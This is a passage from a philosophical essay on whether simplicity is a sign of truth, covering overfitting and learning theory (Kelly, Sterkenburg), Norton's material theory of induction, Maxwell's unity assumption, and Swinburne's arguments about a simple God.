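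We also have to choose the families before seeing the data. Otherwise, we could take the parabola 1.0 + 0.8*n* + 0.3*n*², treat all three numbers as fixed, and call it a family with one member. It would get the best score, because it would fit perfectly with no adjustable parameters. Forster and Sober discuss this difficulty and call it the subfamily problem. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) replies to a version of it. He says that guarantees of this kind concern what will probably happen when someone chooses the families first and then collects data, so they do not apply to a curve written to match the readings. Bayes' theorem, as noted earlier, makes no distinction between curves chosen before and after the data.

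### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, who criticised the Bayesian defence of the razor as circular, offers his own defence, which aims at truth instead of prediction. Suppose scientists want to know whether the law of the spring is straight or curved, and can keep making their measurements more precise. They will eventually detect any curve, though a slight one may take a long time. But if the law is straight, they can never rule out a curve too slight for their current instruments.

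As with Schulte's policy for undetected particles, a scientist who assumes that the law is straight until a curve appears will change her mind at most once, while one who starts by assuming a curve may change hers twice. Kelly extends this reasoning to problems with many levels of complexity, and also counts how many false answers a method gives and how late its errors and changes of mind occur. In his 2007 paper on the puzzle of simplicity, he proves that a method minimizes these quantities in the worst case only if it always chooses the simplest theory compatible with experience and keeps that theory while it remains the simplest. He calls this the "straightest possible path to the truth".

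Kelly's argument also works in a complicated world, where scientists would have to change their minds many times but would not have to return to theories they had given up. However, the argument compares worst cases, and the scientist who assumed a curve would never have to change his mind if measurements revealed one early. Like Schulte's policy, it also doesn't show that the simplest theory compatible with today's evidence is probably true. Sterkenburg observes that finding the truth is an aim of inquiry in its own right, but wanting to find it as quickly as possible is partly a practical concern.

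*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg 2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, summarises several of Kelly's objections to defences of simplicity based on prediction. One is that people act on their theories, and their actions can change the conditions in which the theories predicted well. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Kelly also objects that overfitting requires random error in the data. The original spring readings of 2, 4 and 6 centimetres were exact, so there was no error to fit, but we still had to choose between the straight line and its rivals.

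### Guarantees from learning theory

Sterkenburg thinks these objections are fair. In his view, they concern the limits of the predictive approach, and simplicity can be justified within those limits. He relies on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well computer programs can learn from examples. In one of his illustrations, an underwater camera photographs whatever swims through a narrow part of a river, and conservationists want to count the seabass. They label a sample of the pictures by hand. A program then looks for a rule that will identify seabass in new pictures from the size of the main object and the average brightness of the picture.

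The theory measures the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of pictures that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "call it a seabass if it is larger than *t*", where *t* can be any size, form a family with a VC dimension of 1. We can label a single picture either way by changing *t*, but with two pictures, no value of *t* labels the smaller object a seabass and the larger one something else. A family of rules that also uses brightness can have a higher VC dimension.

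If a family's VC dimension is finite, every rule in it will probably have a similar error rate on the sample and on new pictures, provided the sample is large enough. Apart from a constant factor, the largest likely difference is:

√((*V* − ln *δ*) ÷ *m*)

Here *V* is the VC dimension, *m* is the number of labelled pictures, and *δ* is the risk we accept of getting an unrepresentative sample. If *V* is infinite, no sample is large enough to provide this guarantee. The guarantee therefore requires a family of limited flexibility, and a smaller *V* makes it stronger. This holds whether the best way to identify seabass is simple or complicated.

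But the guarantee is only that we will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the family, and the best one may be poor. A family with a single rule is as simple as possible, but it leaves the program nothing to learn. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who objected in 1999 that the theory gives no guidance on which small family to choose, and agrees with him. Mathematicians have proved that every learning method does badly in some situations where another would do well, so we have to choose a family using what we already know about the subject.

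His 2026 paper goes further by justifying a compromise between simplicity and fit. Instead of choosing one simple family, we arrange many families in order of VC dimension and add a penalty that grows with *V* to each rule's error on the sample. Sterkenburg considers 100 families, each containing the one before it, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Using all of them adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the top of the fraction in the formula. With *δ* = 0.05, we can compare the result with using only the largest family:

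| Simplest family that contains the best rule | Change in the limit on error |
|---|---|
| 25th | 44% tighter |
| 100th | 2% looser |

We therefore gain a lot if a fairly simple family contains the best rule, and lose very little if none does. Sterkenburg adds that we can probably tell which situation we are in. If the method selects a rule from a simple family and the rule fits the sample well, we have some reason to trust it. If the rule fits badly, or comes from one of the most complex families, we have reason to reconsider the families we chose.

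This is a good reason to favor simple families when we want to predict and don't know how complicated the world is. It gives much weaker support to Swinburne's thesis, because VC dimension measures the simplicity of families, not of individual laws. A family that contains only a very complicated law is just as simple, by this measure, as a family that contains only 2*n*. The theory also doesn't determine which laws to put in the early families. We would naturally put straight lines before parabolas, but the same theorems hold for other arrangements.

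### More parameters than data

Counting parameters can understate or overstate how flexible a family of curves is. The curves sin(*αx*) have only one adjustable parameter, but Sterkenburg notes that their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable choice of *α* can make the curve wiggle as rapidly as we like. The formula (*a* + *b*)*n* has two adjustable parameters, but it describes the same straight lines as the one-parameter formula *an*.

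The difficulty also arises in practice with neural networks, which are computer programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a network to read handwritten digits. According to Sterkenburg, they tried to give it as few free parameters as possible without losing too much computing power, partly to reduce the VC dimension. Since then, researchers have built networks with far more parameters than training examples. Some fit their training data perfectly, including the errors, and still predict well.

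Researchers call this benign interpolation. A related finding is called double descent. As a network is made larger, its errors on new data may first fall, then rise as it becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again as it grows further. We would expect the initial fall and rise from overfitting, but not the second fall.

The spring can illustrate how a perfect fit might be harmless. Suppose we can hang loads of any size on it, and we modify the law "2 centimetres per unit of load" by adding a very narrow spike at each of the three loads we measured, just high or deep enough to match the inaccurate reading. This law fits as well as the parabola and has more adjustable numbers, but it correctly predicts 8.0 centimetres for a load of four. The parabola bends everywhere to fit the errors, so they affect its predictions for every load. With the spiked law,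 they affect only loads almost identical to those we measured, and a new load will hardly ever be one of these. Networks may work quite differently, but the example shows that the harm done by fitting errors does not depend only on the number of parameters.

These networks are therefore counterexamples to the general claim that a model with more parameters will predict worse, but not to Akaike's theorem. The theorem assumes, among other things, that enough data would determine the best value of each parameter, whereas in a large network many different settings can produce the same predictions.

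It is less clear what should replace the number of parameters. The VC dimension of a very large network is too high to give a useful guarantee. Mikhail Belkin, whom Sterkenburg quotes, suggests basing a new theory on "a very pure form of Occam's razor", in which a good method picks an especially simple or smooth function from all those that fit the data perfectly. A larger network can represent more functions, so it may include smoother ones. On this view, complexity still matters, but it is the complexity of the function the network learns, not of all the functions it could have learned.

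Researchers would then need a way to measure the simplicity of a single function, the problem Swinburne's facets were meant to solve. Smoothness, for example, depends on which quantities we use. At a fixed temperature, a graph of a gas's pressure against its volume is a curve, but a graph of its pressure against its density is a straight line. VC dimension avoids this problem because it concerns whole families of functions and doesn't depend on how we describe their members. Some large networks learn well without any explicit penalty for complexity, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether this makes even the compromise between fit and simplicity less relevant.

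### Swinburne's reply

In 1975 Sober tried to define simplicity by its usefulness, proposing that the simplest hypothesis is the one that requires the least additional information to answer our questions. According to Langtry, Swinburne replied that simplicity in this sense is irrelevant to probable truth. Swinburne could say the same about AIC, though he was not discussing it. As the example of the slightly stiffening spring shows, AIC can favor a family even when we know that the true law is not in it.

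Kelly and Sterkenburg argue that we have good reasons to prefer simplicity whether or not it is a sign of truth. Swinburne's reply applies to them too, because neither shows that a simple theory is more probably true than a complex one that fits the data equally well. But neither claims to show this, and the reply gives us no reason to reject their view.

Predictive accuracy isn't entirely separate from truth either, because a prediction such as "The fourth reading will be within half a centimetre of 8" is itself true or false. Part of Swinburne's thesis is that the simplest hypothesis makes the predictions most likely to be true. Forster and Sober's argument supports something close to this for noisy data, without first showing that the hypothesis itself is probable.

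The argument also weakens some of Swinburne's evidence. He bases his criteria on the judgements of scientists and other experts, and takes those judgements to be about which theories are probably true. But an astronomer who refuses to add a term to a formula may just be worried about overfitting. Forster thinks scientists usually care more about whether a theory is highly accurate than whether it is exactly right. If so, many of their choices of simpler theories are weak evidence that they regard simplicity as a sign of truth.

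To find out whether they do, we need cases where overfitting is not a concern, such as Swinburne's comparison between the exponents 2 and 2.00000000001. Neither exponent is adjustable, so the risk of fitting errors in the data cannot explain why people prefer 2.

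## Is simplicity a stand-in for facts about the subject?

Lines of force that spread evenly through three-dimensional space thin out with the square of the distance. This gives physicists a reason to prefer an exponent of exactly 2 that doesn't depend on 2 being a small whole number. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that whenever simplicity gives us a good reason for a belief, it is standing in for facts about the particular subject that would take longer to state. He denies that any general principle makes simpler hypotheses more probable.

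Norton's easiest example is a line of alternating left and right bird footprints on a beach. One ordinary bird could have made them. So could two one-legged birds, one hopping behind the other, or a flock of one-legged birds that each touched down once. We choose the single bird and call it the simplest explanation. Farther along the beach, many tracks criss-cross the sand. One busy bird could have made them all by flying from spot to spot, and we would have to choose that explanation if we always posited as few causes as possible, but most of us would think of a flock. Norton explains both judgements by what we know about birds. One-legged birds are rare and would hardly follow each other in step, whereas flocks are common and such busy lone birds are not.

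Swinburne would not choose the busy bird either, because he lets background evidence outweigh the advantage of positing fewer things. So the example refutes only a cruder rule than his. But it suggests that once we account for what we know about birds, simplicity may give us no further reason to prefer one explanation over another.

### The Moon and the kitchen fire

In the *Principia*, Newton argued that ordinary gravity keeps the Moon in its orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, and it accelerates toward the Earth at about 0.00272 metres per second squared. If the force on it follows the inverse-square law, that force would be 60², or 3,600, times as strong at the Earth's surface. A Moon brought down here would then accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, as a dropped stone does. Newton concluded that the force on the Moon is the same as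 the force on the stone, citing his rule against unnecessary causes and his second rule, that we should assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible.

Norton thinks the rules add nothing, because Newton also gave a more specific reason. If the force on the Moon were something other than gravity, both forces would act on a Moon near the ground, and it would fall twice as fast as a stone. Newton could rule this out because he assumed the Moon's matter would behave here like any other matter. This was a substantial claim about the world, since an old tradition held that the heavens were made of different matter.

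Norton admits that this is a kind of simplicity assumption. Swinburne could add that Newton had no piece of the Moon to examine, and that positing one kind of matter instead of two is simpler by Swinburne's own criteria. But we can understand and use Newton's assumption without a general preference for fewer kinds of thing. Norton is right about how the argument works, but his account doesn't explain what entitled Newton to the assumption.

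The same rule misled Newton elsewhere. One of his examples was "the light of our culinary fire and of the sun". A cooking fire burns fuel, but the Sun shines by nuclear fusion. Norton suggests that Newton assumed only burning could produce such intense light, so his conclusion depended on that assumption being true.

### Which curve to try first

People who fit curves to measurements commonly try a straight line first, then a parabola, then something more complicated. Astronomers did not do this when they found a new comet. Norton cites James Watson's description, from 1861, of how they tried a parabola first, then an ellipse and finally a hyperbola. One formula for the comet's distance *r* from the Sun covers all three curves:

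*r* = *L* ÷ (1 + *e* cos θ)

Here θ is the angle around the Sun measured from the comet's closest approach, *L* sets the width of the curve, and *e* is the eccentricity. The curve is a circle if *e* = 0, an ellipse if 0 < *e* < 1, a parabola if *e* = 1, and a hyperbola if *e* > 1.

Newton's theory of gravity limits a comet to an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola, apart from small disturbances by other bodies. Astronomers started with the parabola because they knew that most comets have very elongated orbits and are visible only near the Sun, where such an orbit is hard to tell from a parabola. Norton suspects that they tried the ellipse before the hyperbola because a comet on an ellipse returns, which gives us more chances to see it, while a comet on a hyperbola passes the Sun only once. A comet on a nearly straight path would have to move much faster than the comets astronomers normally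 see.

We have to know something about comets to prefer the parabola as a first guess. It fixes *e* at 1, which leaves one fewer number to adjust, but that alone can't justify the preference, because a circle also fixes *e*, at 0, and would be a bad first guess for a comet.

Tide tables are a harder case for general ideas of simplicity. The water level in a harbour rises and falls in a complicated rhythm that we can represent as a sum of regular waves. The standard mathematical method uses waves with frequencies in the ratio 1, 2, 3 and so on. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed in 1867 to take the frequencies from the movements of the Moon and Sun instead. The Moon's main wave peaks about every 12 hours and 25 minutes, and the Sun's peaks every 12 hours. The two waves drift in and out of step over about 14.8 days, which is why very high tides alternate with modest ones.

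Norton reports that the agency responsible for American tide tables uses a standard list of 37 waves, and that some estuaries need over a hundred. Swinburne ranks small whole numbers as simpler than awkward fractions, but analysts who used only the simpler frequencies would need many waves to reproduce the effect of a few of Thomson's.

### Sober's family trees

Elliott Sober had defended a similar view in *Reconstructing the Past* (1988). In 1975, he had treated simplicity as the same virtue in every science. As Velasco explains in a review, Sober instead argues in the 1988 book that what parsimony means, and whether it gives us a reason to prefer a hypothesis, depends on background assumptions that vary from case to case. Norton quotes Sober's summary: "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory".

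Sober wrote about how biologists work out which species are most closely related, such as whether humans are closer to chimpanzees than to gorillas. One method is to choose the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose humans and chimpanzees share a trait that gorillas lack, that the common ancestor of all three lacked it too, and that no species loses the trait after gaining it. If humans and chimpanzees are the closest relatives, the trait could have evolved once, in an ancestor they don't share with gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas are the closest relatives, it must have evolved twice.

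How much this matters depends on how easily the trait evolves. If it has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on any branch of the tree, the observation favors the first tree by about 100 to 1. If instead it has a 1 in 2 chance of appearing on the separate human and chimpanzee branches, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance on any branch that two species share, the observation supports both trees almost equally, although the first still requires fewer changes. Sober adds in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* that biologists often have data for which the tree with the fewest changes is not the one that makes the data most probable. The two methods always agree only under certain assumptions about how evolution works.

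### Could simplicity be a default?

We could accept all these examples and still treat simplicity as a default that we follow unless we know something that counts against it. Alan Baker has proposed treating general rules of induction this way. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that a default has to work most of the time. The rule "All observed *F*s have been *G*, so the next *F* will be *G*" almost always fails if *F* and *G* can be anything.

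Marie Curie, for example, prepared a little radium chloride, found that its crystals were like those of barium chloride, and concluded that all radium chloride forms such crystals. Her sample was also tiny and in Paris, but she did not generalize those properties. Crystallographers had spent more than a century finding out which properties of crystals they could generalize. Swinburne's preference for easily observed properties would not have been enough to single out crystal form, since it is easier to see that a sample is tiny than to identify its crystal form.

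But facts about a subject can't settle every question about inference. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues, against Norton, that the main disputes between theories of induction concern the standards and aims of induction, not facts. For example, no measurement of a spring can determine whether we should aim for accurate predictions, as AIC does, or for the true family of laws, as BIC does.

### A third force, and Swinburne's answer

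Pruss (2024), in *The epistemic force of beauty in laws of nature*, imagines a universe where physicists have discovered two fundamental forces, both of which weaken with the cube of the distance. A few phenomena seem to require a third force. An inverse-square law and a slightly more complicated inverse-cube law both fit the data for it. Pruss thinks it reasonable to choose the inverse-cube law because the other forces follow that pattern. He says simplicity would favor the inverse-square law, and he attributes the choice to beauty. Norton could attribute it to what physicists had learned about forces in that universe. If its space had four dimensions, the geometric argument would even explain the pattern.

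Swinburne had already answered this kind of objection in his 2001 book *Epistemic Justification*. He says that when we are right to prefer a complicated equation, it is because theories in neighbouring fields have equations of a similar form, so the complicated equation makes our overall picture of the world simpler. Pruss looked at the third law by itself, but the three laws together are simpler if they share an exponent. This is a good reply as long as the inverse-cube law is only slightly more complicated. If it needed several extra terms, they might outweigh the advantage of a shared exponent.

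Swinburne treats economics the same way. Colin Howson had objected that economists regard simple forecasting hypotheses as very unlikely. Swinburne replies that very simple hypotheses have worked badly in economics, while the simplest hypotheses of a certain degree of complexity have done better. A new hypothesis of that degree of complexity therefore fits what economists already accept. Norton could agree and say that this experience is all the justification economists need.

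More fundamentally, Swinburne argues that we need simplicity to choose the background facts themselves. Suppose chemists are studying a substance *x*. They know the elements and how atoms bond, and experiments have shown what *x* forms from and what it breaks down into. Even so, more than one formula is possible, because *x* could contain a kind of atom that exists nowhere else, which appears when *x* forms and vanishes when it breaks down.

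Chemists would call that absurd because it conflicts with the laws they accept. Swinburne agrees, but asks why it is absurd. If there are twenty accepted laws, everything observed so far also fits a set of laws in which those twenty hold for every substance except *x*, and four quite different laws hold for *x*. The strange atom fits this alternative background. Swinburne says we reject the alternative because it is vastly less simple.

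Swinburne concludes that the criterion of fit with background evidence "boils down to" simplicity and yielding the data. Since we could invent a background to suit any hypothesis, citing background facts never explains why we should believe those facts rather than invented ones.

Some assumption must rule out the doctored chemistry, but it could be much narrower than Swinburne's list of facets. Expecting the laws of chemistry to make no exception for a single substance would be enough. Someone could expect this without agreeing with Swinburne that small numbers are more probable than large ones, or that one puma is a more probable explanation for killed livestock than two.

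### Two criteria that choose the same theories

Göhner and colleagues grant that fit with background evidence and overall simplicity pick out the same theories, but they deny that the two are one criterion. They divide background evidence into data and theories, and count fit with background data as part of yielding the data, so the dispute is about fit with background theories. One of their reasons for separating fit from simplicity is that the two differ in meaning, just as "equal sides" and "equal angles" differ in meaning even though a triangle has one exactly when it has the other.

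Swinburne needs only the claim that once we have judged the simplicity of the whole, fit gives us no further reason for belief. That claim could be true even if "simplicity" and "fit" differ in meaning, so this objection does not count against it. But even if the two criteria always agree, that does not show that simplicity is the more basic one, because we might call a set of theories simple because they fit together. *Simplicity and natural theology* argues similarly, deriving what is right about simplicity from coherence.

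Their other reason concerns what scientists do before they choose a theory. Physicists rely on accepted theories, not on simplicity, to build particle detectors and to allow for effects that could distort the readings. New data often create the choice between theories, as Galileo's observations of the phases of Venus did for Copernicus's system. Data also differ in importance. The bending of starlight and the motion of Mercury supported general relativity far more than most of its other successful predictions, because they conflicted with classical physics.

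Bayes' theorem explains the difference in importance, because only observations on which two theories differ can change the odds between them. Swinburne can also say that he was describing how to judge theories on the available data, not how to obtain more. But Göhner and colleagues also use the detectors to argue that science could approach the truth without simplicity being a sign of truth. If accepted theories are approximately true, scientists can use them to build reliable instruments, and then use the instruments to find better theories. Göhner and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a priori that accepted theories are approximately true.

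### What supports the background facts?

Norton also has to explain where the background facts come from. Curie relied on facts about crystals, but crystallographers needed evidence for those facts, and further facts to justify what they inferred from the evidence. In the epilogue to his 2021 book, Norton admits that there is "something like a regress lurking about".

Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that the supporting facts need not become more and more general without end. In a mature science they support each other. For example, archaeologists can use radiocarbon dating to check dates from traditional historical methods, and scientists have used those methods to check and calibrate radiocarbon dating. Norton compares such a science to an arch, in which the stones hold each other up.

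Scientists have to start with provisional assumptions, for which they must later find independent support. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them around the Earth fitted together as tightly as possible, but nobody found independent support for this. Copernicus's assumption that the planets go around the Sun also allowed astronomers to calculate the distances, and the success of Newton's mechanics later supported it.

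Norton thinks a circle of support is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves a question undecided, and that scientists can respond by revising their claims or looking for more evidence. He argues that if two rival sciences each supported themselves in this way, their competition would be unstable. New evidence for one would give its supporters more facts to reason from and weaken the other, until one collapsed.

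That is plausible for Ptolemy and Copernicus, whose followers disagreed about things that astronomers could eventually check. But a rival theory could copy all of accepted science and add that its laws will change in 2050. Until then, every crystal and radiocarbon date will fit both equally well, so no new evidence can start the collapse. Norton can say that fitting the evidence is not the same as being supported by it, and that no fact we know gives us reason to expect a change. This is true if we reason from the science we accept, but someone who accepted the rival would count the coming change among the known facts.

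Swinburne raises a similar problem for the philosopher Richard Boyd, who held that accepted theories help determine which new theories count as plausible. Swinburne argues that if principles of inference could support themselves in a circle, a crazy theory backed by crazy principles would be as likely to be true as a sensible theory backed by sensible ones.

Norton answers that such competing systems do not arise in mature sciences. He also thinks that induction is justified by the way the parts of a whole science support each other, not by any single principle. This is a reasonable account of how scientists justify their beliefs. It contains no argument against someone who starts from a different system, although it is hard to see what argument could persuade such a person.

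### Assuming a unified universe

Maxwell thinks that physics rests on the assumption that the universe has a unified structure, whether or not physicists admit it. He draws this conclusion because they would not accept a law of gravity that changes at midnight on some future date, however well it fitted their observations.

Maxwell proposes that physicists state this assumption openly, along with others that are more specific or less so. The most specific is a blueprint of what the world consists of. At various times physicists have thought that the world consists of small rigid bodies that interact only by touching, of points that attract and repel each other at a distance, or of fields. Maxwell thinks that the blueprint of any given period is almost certainly false and that physicists will have to replace it. They are less likely to have to give up the broader assumption that some unified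 theory is true. The most modest assumption is that we know something about our surroundings and can learn enough more to act with some success.

Even the assumption of complete unity could turn out to be wrong. If the universe had three separate fundamental forces, physicists would make better progress by assuming three than by assuming one. On Maxwell's view, standards of simplicity can therefore improve as physicists adopt better blueprints. Swinburne does not revise his basic standards in response to observations. But he comes close to Maxwell when he writes in *Epistemic Justification* that anyone who thinks simpler theories are more probable also thinks the world as a whole is more probably simple than complex.

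Maxwell also tries to show that a changing law is less unified whatever notation we use. His example, published in 2000, is a law of gravity that follows the inverse square until the end of 2005 and the inverse cube from then on. Aliens might have a single symbol that covers both periods, so the law would look constant in their notation. But if we and the aliens watched a working model of a solar system that obeyed this law, we could all tell whether it showed a time before or after the change. We could not do that with Newton's law, which produces the same motions at any date.

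Astronomers saw no such change in 2006, but we can always replace the refuted law with one that has a later date. Maxwell's model shows that the new law is also disunified, but it doesn't show that the law is false. To reject it, we need his assumptions about the universe. One of the most modest is that if anything radically different happens elsewhere, we can discover it from where we are. If we apply this assumption to time as well as space, it rules out a change in 2050 of which there is no sign beforehand.

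### What each position takes for granted

Swinburne assumes that his standards of simplicity are correct, and he regards them as a priori, so no observation could count against them. Norton assumes that we may start from the science we have. He can give up any part of it when the evidence requires, but he needs the rest to judge that evidence. Maxwell assumes that the universe is unified, and has weaker assumptions to fall back on if it is not.

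Norton's starting point is the most useful one for most research. An astronomer needs to know about comets to try a parabola first, and someone predicting tides needs to know how the Moon moves. Neither Swinburne's facets of simplicity nor Maxwell's idea of unity would have led them to these choices without those facts. Norton's approach helps less with theories that cover everything, because fewer outside facts are available to support them.

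Critics who think a theory should be only as complex as it needs to be can use Norton's approach to work out how much complexity it needs. For example, facts about the Moon, the Sun and the coastline explain why a harbour's tide table may need a hundred waves. But the approach is limited, because these critics have to take it for granted that the Moon will still raise tides in 2051.

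## Is a simpler world more likely? Nothing, God and metaphysics

Astronomers could use facts about comets to decide which curve to try first, but we have no such facts to help us decide why there is a universe at all, because a theory that covers everything leaves no facts outside it. Swinburne thinks we can still use simplicity to judge between answers. But if the simplest answer is wrong, we may never find out, since the rival answers all fit what we observe.

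### The empty world

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why there is something rather than nothing. He thought the question needed an answer because "nothing" is "simpler and easier" than "something". Swinburne agrees. Grünbaum quotes him as saying that "the most natural state of affairs is simply nothing", by which he means no universe and no God. Both Leibniz and Swinburne conclude that the universe exists because God made it. Leibniz's God exists necessarily and so needs no further cause. Swinburne thinks God might not have existed, which is why his "nothing" excludes God too.

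Grünbaum and Swinburne argued about this in a philosophy journal from 2000 to 2005. Grünbaum (2000), in *A new critique of theological interpretations of physical cosmology*, began by asking in return why there should be just nothing rather than something. Swinburne published a reply the same year. In his 2009 paper, Grünbaum grants for the sake of argument that an empty world would be the simplest, but says that being simplest does nothing to make a world exist. It is logically possible for the person in front of us to turn into an elephant, but nobody feels a need to explain why this doesn't happen. It would be puzzling that the universe exists only if we had some reason to expect nothing. Grünbaum traces that expectation to the Christian doctrine that everything depends on God at every moment. Aristotle, who did not hold this doctrine, thought the universe was eternal and uncreated.

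Grünbaum also looks for evidence that nothingness is natural, and finds none. In one model that general relativity allows, the universe expands from a point and later collapses. The laws of nature keep its total mass constant for as long as it exists, so nothing outside it has to stop it from vanishing. In the steady-state theory that Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed in 1948, new hydrogen keeps appearing without a cause, which keeps the density of matter constant as the galaxies move apart. Astronomers gave this theory up because its predictions failed, not because they found it unnatural for matter to appear. These examples concern how a universe behaves once it exists, so they do not show that it is natural for a universe to exist. But Grünbaum only needs to show that science does not support the view that nothingness is natural.

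His reply works well against the idea that there would be nothing unless something prevented it. But Swinburne could claim more modestly that an empty world is the most probable one before we consider any evidence. This is a claim about what to expect, not about what worlds tend to do, and it follows naturally from his thesis about simplicity.

However, the modest claim does not help him to argue for God. Suppose that God would be certain to make a universe, and that we start with a probability of 90% for nothing at all, 6% for God and 4% for a universe without God. Since there is a universe, we can rule out nothing, and God's probability rises to 6 out of 10, or 60%. If we start instead with 10% for nothing, 54% for God and 36% for a universe without God, God's probability again becomes 60%. The result depends only on the ratio of God's starting probability to that of a universe without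 God, which is 3 to 2 in both cases. A higher probability for nothing makes the universe more surprising, but it also leaves less probability for God to start with.

The need criterion gives us no reason to expect an empty world, because a rule against positing unnecessary things does not imply that there are probably few things. A defender of the criterion can therefore accept that the universe exists without finding it surprising. Leibniz's question then has no answer, and Grünbaum thinks it does not need one because it rests on a false assumption.

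### Simple theories and simple worlds

"Nothing exists" is a simple theory that describes a simple world, but simple theories do not always describe simple things. Langtry compares the hypothesis "there are horses" with the hypothesis that there are insects with a particular genetic code, specified in detail. The first hypothesis is simpler, but any such insect is simpler than a horse. Similarly, a few short laws can describe a universe with billions of galaxies.

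In *Is Simplicity that Simple?*, Qureshi-Hurst (2021) accuses Swinburne of moving from the fact that scientists look for simple theories to the assumption that the world is simple. She quotes the philosopher A. N. Whitehead's advice to "seek simplicity and distrust it", and adds that physics has become more complicated over time. Its current theory of matter has seventeen fundamental particles, and many physicists built it up piece by piece.

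Swinburne can answer the historical point as he can the one about Thales, by saying that the complicated theories won because they fitted the evidence better. But the distinction is still important for his argument about God. Langtry points out that even if "there is a God" is a very simple hypothesis, it does not follow that God is a simple being. Nor does it follow from God's being simple that the hypothesis is simple.

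### God as the place where explanation stops

In *The poverty of theistic cosmology* (2004), Grünbaum extended his criticism from the existence of the universe to its laws. Scientists explain some laws by deriving them from others, but the most basic laws have no further explanation. Grünbaum argued that saying God willed these laws does not explain why they are as they are. Swinburne replied in *Second reply to Grünbaum* (2005) that God is the simplest possible stopping point for explanation and makes certain features of the universe more probable. Grünbaum's *Rejoinder to Richard Swinburne's 'Second Reply to Grunbaum'* (2005) ended the exchange.

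A particular detail, such as the charge of the electron, illustrates Grünbaum's worry. Nobody could work out its value from the existence of God. If we add that God wanted it to have that value, we replace an unexplained number with an unexplained wish. But Swinburne is mainly trying to explain more general facts. The universe contains a vast number of particles of a few kinds, and all particles of the same kind behave in the same simple way. Their behavior makes human bodies possible. Swinburne thinks a good God would have reason to make people who can choose between good and evil, and that their choices would have predictable effects only in an orderly universe.

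How much God would explain depends partly on what laws of nature are. If a law only summarises the powers of separate things, as in Swinburne's 2010 account, a single creator would explain why the powers of so many electrons match. If laws are real things that govern particles, one law already covers every electron, so there is less for God to explain. Swinburne says his main argument works on either account, but he finds the second implausible because it requires abstract properties, joined in a "Platonic heaven", to influence ordinary objects.

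### How Swinburne builds a simple God

Swinburne starts from the idea that a person must exist for a time, have some power, make choices and hold some true beliefs. Each of these could have a limit, and he thinks a limit is a complication. The simplest person would therefore exist forever, be able to do anything logically possible, and be perfectly free, meaning they have no desires that conflict with reason.

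He derives God's other traditional properties from these:

- Knowledge follows from power. To be able to choose to start a third world war, for example, God must know that there have been two.
- Goodness follows from knowledge and freedom. Swinburne thinks that believing an action to be good gives a person some desire to do it, so someone who knows what is good and has no contrary desires will do it.
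- God is present everywhere in the sense of being able to act anywhere directly, without a body.

Swinburne concludes that God has one essential property, everlasting omnipotence. He counts perfect freedom as the absence of a property, because it is just a lack of interfering desires.

Swinburne also uses simplicity to decide what kind of God to believe in. Most Christian thinkers have held that God knows everything that will happen. Swinburne's God does not know his own future choices, because if he did, he could not make them freely. Which way Uranus rotates makes no difference to the goodness of the universe. If God had always known which way he would choose, a desire with no reason behind it would have had to determine the choice. God would need a great many such desires, which would make him more complicated. Swinburne applies the principle consistently, but we could not check by observation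 whether it has led him to the right God.

Swinburne compares God with the simplest physical starting point he can think of, a single particle with no size. To produce a universe like ours, the particle would need particular powers, such as an exact mass and charge. We could suppose instead that it had the power to produce a good universe and always used it. But then it would need a further power to stop other things from producing bad results, and as a physical object it would have to be in a particular place. Swinburne thinks a person needs fewer properties to achieve the same result, mainly because believing that something is good is already a motive for doing it.

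The comparison relies heavily on treating a mind as simple. God's beliefs cover every past event and every necessary truth, which seems like an enormous amount of content. Swinburne replies that having beliefs is not like containing objects. When we look at a scene, we acquire countless beliefs at once, in a single state that we have not yet put into words, and he thinks God's knowledge is like that. The analogy shows that we can have many beliefs without listing them, but not that a state with so much content is simple. In our own case, such a state depends on a very complicated brain.

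### Can one short phrase make theism simple?

In a 1994 book, Swinburne argued that all of God's properties amount to one property, "pure, limitless, intentional power". He reasoned that because this property is simple, the claim that there is a God is simple too.

Langtry doubts that a simple property always makes for a simple hypothesis. Being cancerous seems a more complex property than being perfectly spherical. But "something is cancerous" and "something is perfectly spherical" each posit one thing with one property, and both properties are about equally easy to observe. The two hypotheses are therefore about equally simple by Swinburne's own criteria, even though one property seems more complex.

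Swinburne infers that the long traditional description of God is simpler than it looks because he takes it to be logically equivalent to "there is a being with limitless power". Langtry also points out that, if the two are equivalent, we could equally conclude that limitless power is more complicated than it sounds. He claims only that this argument fails to show that theism is simple, not that theism is complicated.

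The equation *A* = 0 raised the same problem, and Swinburne could answer it there by asking what we have to understand first. If we apply that test to omnipotence, we have to understand being able to do something before we can understand being able to do everything. We also need the idea of a logically possible state of affairs, and some qualifications to avoid paradoxes. Swinburne admits that philosophers have found omnipotence very hard to define, but maintains that the concept itself is simple.

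Another approach is to ask how well God's properties fit together. *Simplicity and natural theology* derives whatever is right about simplicity from coherence and considers what this would mean for Swinburne's arguments about God. His God seems to do well in one respect, because knowledge and goodness follow from power and freedom. But coherence could also include how well God fits with the rest of what we believe, and here the result is less clear. Swinburne says that no higher-level hypothesis could explain theism, so its simplicity depends only on its own features.

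### Unlimited power or merely enormous power?

A being with enormous but limited power could have made the universe, and nothing we observe seems to require more power than that. Swinburne still prefers a God without limits because he thinks infinite values are simpler than large finite ones. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, defends this preference after reviewing the objections to it, many of them by Jeremy Gwiazda.

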